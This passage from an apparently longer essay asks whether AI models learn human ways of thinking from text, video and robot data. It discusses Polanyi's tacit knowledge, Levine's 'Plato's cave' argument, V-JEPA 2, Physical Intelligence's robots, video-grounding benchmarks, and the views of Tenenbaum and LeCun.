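A resemblance between people and models tells us little about how either solves a task if any competent solver would show it. Examples include effort that rises with difficulty, trouble with faces that all fit one description, and economy in a new game, which directly improves the score. Centaur, by contrast, resembles people because its developers trained it on ten million human choices. Its resemblance is good evidence that these choices are predictable, but it doesn't show that ordinary text had already taught a model to choose as people do.

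It is more interesting that GPT-4o kept using a rule that fails for two vehicles out of ten, because people make the same mistake and the task does not force it. This is a single result from 2024 models and needs repeating with newer ones. Similarities like this are the place to look for human procedures in models, although people and models can make the same mistake for different reasons.

The differences between people and models are easier to interpret. A person's limited memory and her ability to imagine tilting a cup affect how she thinks about almost everything. She rarely writes about either, and a model can predict most of what she writes without having them.

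## Skills that are shown but not described: video and robots

People can do many things that they seldom describe, such as imagining how a cup tilts. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used riding a bicycle as an example of such tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Video might preserve some of what cyclists can't put into words.

### What a film of a cyclist leaves out

A cyclist who begins to tip to the right steers to the right, which brings her upright again. Polanyi noted that she obeys a rule of physics without knowing it. In a steady turn, the radius of her curve is

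r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is her speed, θ is the angle at which she leans, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, so a slow rider has to steer much more sharply.

The written record contains this formula, but nobody learns to ride from it. A rider has no time to calculate, and the formula leaves out gusts of wind and the way she shifts her weight. Practical advice leaves things out too. To turn left, a rider first steers slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle to the left. Most people do this without noticing, so they don't mention it when explaining how to turn.

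A film shot from close enough shows this small movement to the right and its timing. It doesn't record how hard the rider pushes on the handlebars or the sense of tipping she gets from her inner ear. It may not even show whether she or the bicycle is steering. A bicycle that rolls fast enough will steer into a fall even without a rider, so the same footage could show a woman correcting a wobble or one holding the bars loosely while the bicycle corrects it. Force sensors on the handlebars would distinguish the two cases, much as response times did for Anna and Ben.

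An interviewee in Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about walking in a discussion of AI for robots. Someone whose knee hurts in the morning walks a little differently without needing to think about it. Few people would call this thinking. But a mechanic who hears that an engine is about to fail also knows something he can't fully explain, and this kind of practical judgement matters in many jobs.

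### Minds make text and cameras make video

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has an explanation for why models have learned more reasoning from text than from video. He told Patel in September 2025 that researchers had hoped to get intelligent systems by predicting video even before they tried predicting text. Video prediction models can now make impressive videos, but they can do little else.

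In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine (2025) considers two reasons why a training method as simple as predicting the next token produces something that functions rather like a mind. One is that brains learn by a similarly simple method, which is natural to believe because scientists generally trust theories that are simple and predict well. The other is that language models copy the results of human learning rather than repeat it. People have already worked out from experience which distinctions matter, and their writing contains those distinctions. On this view, training on text is an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". A model that learns from video can't copy those results in the same way, so it has to work out for itself what people learned by living in the world.

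He gave Patel the example of a camera pointed out of a window at clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A network that has to predict the whole scene could model the psychology of crowds or the ice particles in the clouds. It could use all its capacity on the clouds and learn nothing about the pedestrians. As Rothschild also argued, a writer has already selected what matters.

If Levine is right, this is one of the best reasons to think that the human record contains human thinking, since text gives a learner something that footage of the same world does not. But it mainly supports the idea that models acquire people's concepts. Levine writes of a crude copy of cognitive *processes*, and his comparison doesn't show that models copy those too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned about numbers from human text but adds them in its own way.

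The contrast between minds and cameras is also less sharp than it sounds, because people choose what to film and what to keep. A cookery programme, for example, shows the cook testing the cake with a skewer but cuts the forty minutes in the oven, so its editor has done some of the selecting that Levine credits to writers.

### Other reasons why video might lag

Rajasegaran (2025) gives a more mundane explanation, which is that video is easier to predict than text. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a network can often fill in part of a picture from what surrounds it, so it can predict well without learning much.

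This partly restates Levine's point, since text has little repetition because writers leave out what readers can guess. But the lack of repetition can't be the full explanation. Ordinary compression software can remove most of the repetition from a video file, and the result looks like random numbers. No one would expect a network to learn about pedestrians more easily from that, so what writers choose to keep must also matter.

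*InternVideo-Next* instead attributes the problem to network design. It reports that models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a video trail those that learn from videos with captions. Reconstructing every pixel conflicts with learning what a scene is about, while predicting a summary of the scene can lead the network to learn shortcuts. The paper proposes a design meant to avoid both problems. If designs like this closed the gap without captions, Levine's explanation would lose much of its support. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2026) gives an optimistic view of video but starts from the observation that models struggle with visual problems and need many examples to learn them.

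Some results from video generators seem to count against Levine's view. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the company's generator Veo 3 could do various visual tasks, including simple mazes, that nobody had trained it for. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports similar results. But its researchers concede that language has obviously "contaminated" the training data, so one can't attribute the reasoning to the videos alone. They compare the problem to that of aphasia, since most patients had used language for decades before they lost it.

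A cleaner test requires a model that has never learned from language. The Decoder describes a study that took a step toward this by training one model from scratch on text, captioned pictures, raw video and videos of actions. The researchers did not start from an existing language model because its prior knowledge could have distorted the results. Training the same model again without the text and captions would test Levine's claim more directly, although the videos would still contain speech and written signs.

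### A million hours of film and 62 hours of robot arms

Meta's model *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from video by a method designed to avoid the problem of the clouds. The software hides parts of a video, and the network has to predict a summary of each hidden part instead of its pixels. When a cyclist rides past a tree, her position half a second later is predictable, but the flutter of each leaf is not, so a good summary can leave out the leaves. As the survey *World Models* (2026) explains, the model learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. A network that gave every scene the same summary would always predict correctly. To prevent this, the designers take the correct summaries from a slowly changing copy of the network.

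V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It recognized 77.3 per cent of the movements in a standard test. When it predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next, its top five predictions included the right action about 40 per cent of the time.

Video of this kind doesn't show which commands produce which movements. To supply that link, the researchers trained a version of the model on less than 62 hours of video from robots. They then used it to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no data. The robot receives a picture of the goal, such as a cup on the other side of the table. The model predicts how the scene would look after each of several possible series of movements. The robot begins the series whose predicted result is closest to the picture, and plans again after each movement. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 per cent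 for picking up and placing unfamiliar objects.

Sixty-two hours is about 0.006 per cent of a million hours. Most of the information the model needed about how objects look and move therefore seems to have been in the films, and it took only a little robot data to connect this to an arm. But moving a cup is easy compared with riding a bicycle, because the arm can stop and plan again without anything falling over.

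Physical Intelligence starts from a language model instead. Its π0 model combines Google's open model Gemma with one part that processes images and another that produces movements. The training data come mostly from robots that people operate by hand. One robot picked up two T-shirts by mistake and started to fold one. When the other got in the way, the robot threw it back in the bin, and it did the same whenever the researchers repeated the situation. It also stood a shopping bag upright after the bag had tipped over. Levine told Patel that nobody had set out to collect examples of either behavior. He thinks the model combines things that appeared separately in its training data, though he grants that somebody may have picked up a bag while operating a robot.

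Films of people would be a far larger source of data, and Levine expects them to be most useful to a learner that already acts. Someone who watches sport for a year knowing she will have to play tennis studies the footwork and the grip, while someone who is told only afterwards will play badly. The results Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 fit this view well, since films of people began to improve its robots' performance once the model had learned from a sufficiently varied set of robots and tasks.

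Levine argued in a later post that nothing can replace data from real robots, and his readers were divided. One said that watching a lot of Roger Federer hadn't taught them to play like him, perhaps because film doesn't show everything going on inside a player. Another replied that tennis players build most of their skill through drills, which are a substitute for matches. Both are right, but drills are a weaker example than they seem, because a player doing them still swings the racket herself.

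### Watching a film and following it

A model that accepts video doesn't necessarily use it. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested models on cooking videos with the steps in the wrong order. The models often chose the caption that described how people normally cook the dish, even though it contradicted the video. Given a blank video, most of them named the usual next step instead of saying that there was nothing to see. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded correctly to 9.3 per cent of ten-second blank videos and 1 per cent of 45-second ones.

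*Perception Without Engagement* (2026) reached a similar result when it tested 17 models on the causes of events in videos. The models could describe what the clips showed, so poor perception doesn't explain their failures. They largely ignored the clips when reasoning about causes, apparently because they had learned enough from text about what usually happens to answer without them.

The strongest models of late 2026 do much better. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 tasks, 110 on a computer and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot. Each task came with an arbitrary rule, such as the order in which to stack some objects. The model received the rule either in writing or as a video of a person following it. The three models tested without the rule succeeded in at most 8 per cent of runs, so success depended on learning it.

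| Model | Computer: text | Computer: film | Robot: text | Robot: film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 77.3% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 4.0% |

The weaker models often copied the film without learning the rule it showed. On 13 computer tasks, the four weakest succeeded 84.6 per cent of the time when the situation matched the film exactly, but only 46.2 per cent of the time when the items were different. The combined success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed above 85 per cent.

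The models' failures to learn from film are more interesting for the question of process. They learned a rule equally well from film and text if the final result showed it, as a stack of blocks shows its order. They did 4.5 to 9.6 percentage points better with text when the rule concerned which items to select, how to label them or which procedure to follow. A film shows a person drawing boxes round three cards, but not why she chose those three. A chess record likewise gives the rook's move without the reason for it.

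The robot tasks show that a model can know a rule and still often fail to act on it. Before GPT-6 Astra started to move, Liu and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule it had seen. It answered 98 per cent of these questions correctly but completed only 19.6 per cent of the corresponding tasks. On the hardest tasks, which required fine movements or long sequences of steps, no model succeeded more than 8.3 per cent of the time.

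Polanyi's point does not explain all of this gap. Recognizing a rule among several options is easier than applying it over many steps, and Astra also showed a gap on the computer tasks, where it answered 97.3 per cent of the questions correctly but completed only 57.7 per cent of the runs. The models worked the robot through an on-screen control panel. A person had completed every task with the same panel, so the tasks were possible, but she had many years of experience using her own hands. The models also saw the films as still frames they selected, which is enough to learn the order of some blocks but would lose much of the timing of a tennis serve.

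### Tenenbaum and the tower of blocks

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks that minds begin with the ability to build models of the world and use them to choose actions, and that both text and film are therefore the wrong place to start. A mouse learns to move objects around with no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children understand a good deal about objects and people before they can talk. Language then makes these models far more flexible, and a speaker translates between them and words. He would therefore give a machine the ability to build and use such models, and have a language model do the translation. The language model would also recall and suggest pieces from which the machine could put together a model of a new situation.

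His best evidence comes from towers of blocks. In a January 2025 study by Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, models that could process images could name the colours of the blocks but were poor at matching people's judgements of whether a stack would fall. Years earlier, Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick had written a program that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and roughly simulates the next few moments, much as a video game does. Its answers closely matched people's, although it had no training on which towers fall. The approach also works for new questions, such as whether a bump to the table would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor.

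Tenenbaum and his colleagues then replaced the pictures with descriptions. Suppose there are tall stacks of red blocks near the middle of a table and a few short stacks at the edge, and fewer than half the blocks in the short stacks are yellow. Most people would expect more red blocks to fall. A language model turned such descriptions into code for a simulation, and the simulation's results matched people's judgements almost as well as they had with pictures.

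The simulation's judgements vary from one scene to the next as people's do, which is better evidence of a shared procedure than correct answers would be. But Tenenbaum admits that scientists wrote at least part of the simulation, and he regards it as an open problem how a mind or a machine could acquire such a program for itself. The experiment also supports the other side a little, because the language model had learned from text and code how to write a workable simulation of falling blocks. So the record contains a fair amount of what one needs to build a model of the world. A language model still may not use such a simulation when it answers directly. Vafa and colleagues tested models that surely knew Newton's law and found that they didn't apply it to unlabelled numbers.

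The models in the Schulze Buschoff study are now old. Tenenbaum gives a more recent example from December 2025, when GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students but less than 75 per cent on one for eight- and nine-year-olds. This shows that the model's abilities developed in a different order from a child's. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 lacks a world model, since a mathematics contest also tests many other things.

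### Is more recorded data enough?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, agrees with Tenenbaum that text is the wrong foundation, but he wants machines to learn their world models from sensory data. He often compares a language model with a child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, she has taken in

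16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as all the text in a large language model's training data, which nobody could read in a thousand lifetimes.

The arithmetic is correct, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner can use. In Rothschild's example, fifteen seconds of video of a bicycle theft take up 60,000 times as much space as the sentence that reports it. A child born blind receives almost none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes and still learns to talk, reason and find her way around. But she also touches things and moves about, so her case counts more against the claim that machines need to see than against the claim that they need a body.

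According to Quartz, LeCun considers the language-model approach doomed, but most of the money still goes to companies that pursue it. Others expect recorded data to be enough if there is more of it and it is more varied. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the team behind OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 accepts that video contains less intelligence per bit than text, but says that there is vastly more video and that its models are developing internal simulations that respect physics. The team could be right even if Levine is too, since a poor source may be enough in very large amounts.

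Majumdar, in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, also defends predicting whole frames, but for a practical reason. The task is unambiguous because the next frame is the right answer, whereas someone who predicts summaries has to decide what a good summary is. He used to favour summaries, and he still thinks that predicting every pixel makes sense for 10 or 20 seconds ahead but seems both extremely hard and unnecessary for minutes or hours.

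### What a learner gets from acting

A learner given film as well as text is still only watching. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the effect of this on pairs of kittens that they otherwise kept in the dark. One kitten walked in a circle and pulled the other along in a small carriage, so that both saw nearly the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to put out its paws before it touched a surface and to avoid a steep drop. But the other kittens caught up after about two days of moving freely in the light. Similarly, a long period of watching was not enough on its own for V-JEPA 2, but a small amount of acting made it useful.

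Acting also teaches a learner to recover from its own mistakes. Films of good cyclists rarely show a rider about to fall, because good cyclists correct each wobble while it is still small. Suppose a robot that imitates these cyclists makes a slight error in 1 per cent of its movements, and that any error leaves it at an angle no film has shown. On average, it will spend about 37 of its first 100 movements off balance if it can't recover, but only one if it can correct each error at once. It would be most likely to learn these corrections by making errors and trying to recover from them.

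Records can still contain what one learns by acting. A log of a robot's commands, the forces on its joints and what happened next is such a record, and one robot's log can train another, though a cyclist can't pass on her sense of balance this way. The main difficulty is that such a log fits a particular body. A film of a hand shows where a cup should go and roughly how to approach it, but a robot with two metal fingers still has to learn by trying how hard to squeeze.

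Vincent Sitzmann, who works on world models at MIT, hopes eventually to combine both sources. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, he wants to load a pretrained AI onto an unfamiliar robot and let it explore until it learns how its surroundings and its own body work. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates virtual worlds in which an AI agent can learn by trial and error, Quartz reports. An agent can fall off a virtual bicycle repeatedly without damage, but how the bicycle behaves when it is about to fall depends on what Genie 3 learned from its training data, and films of that moment are scarce.
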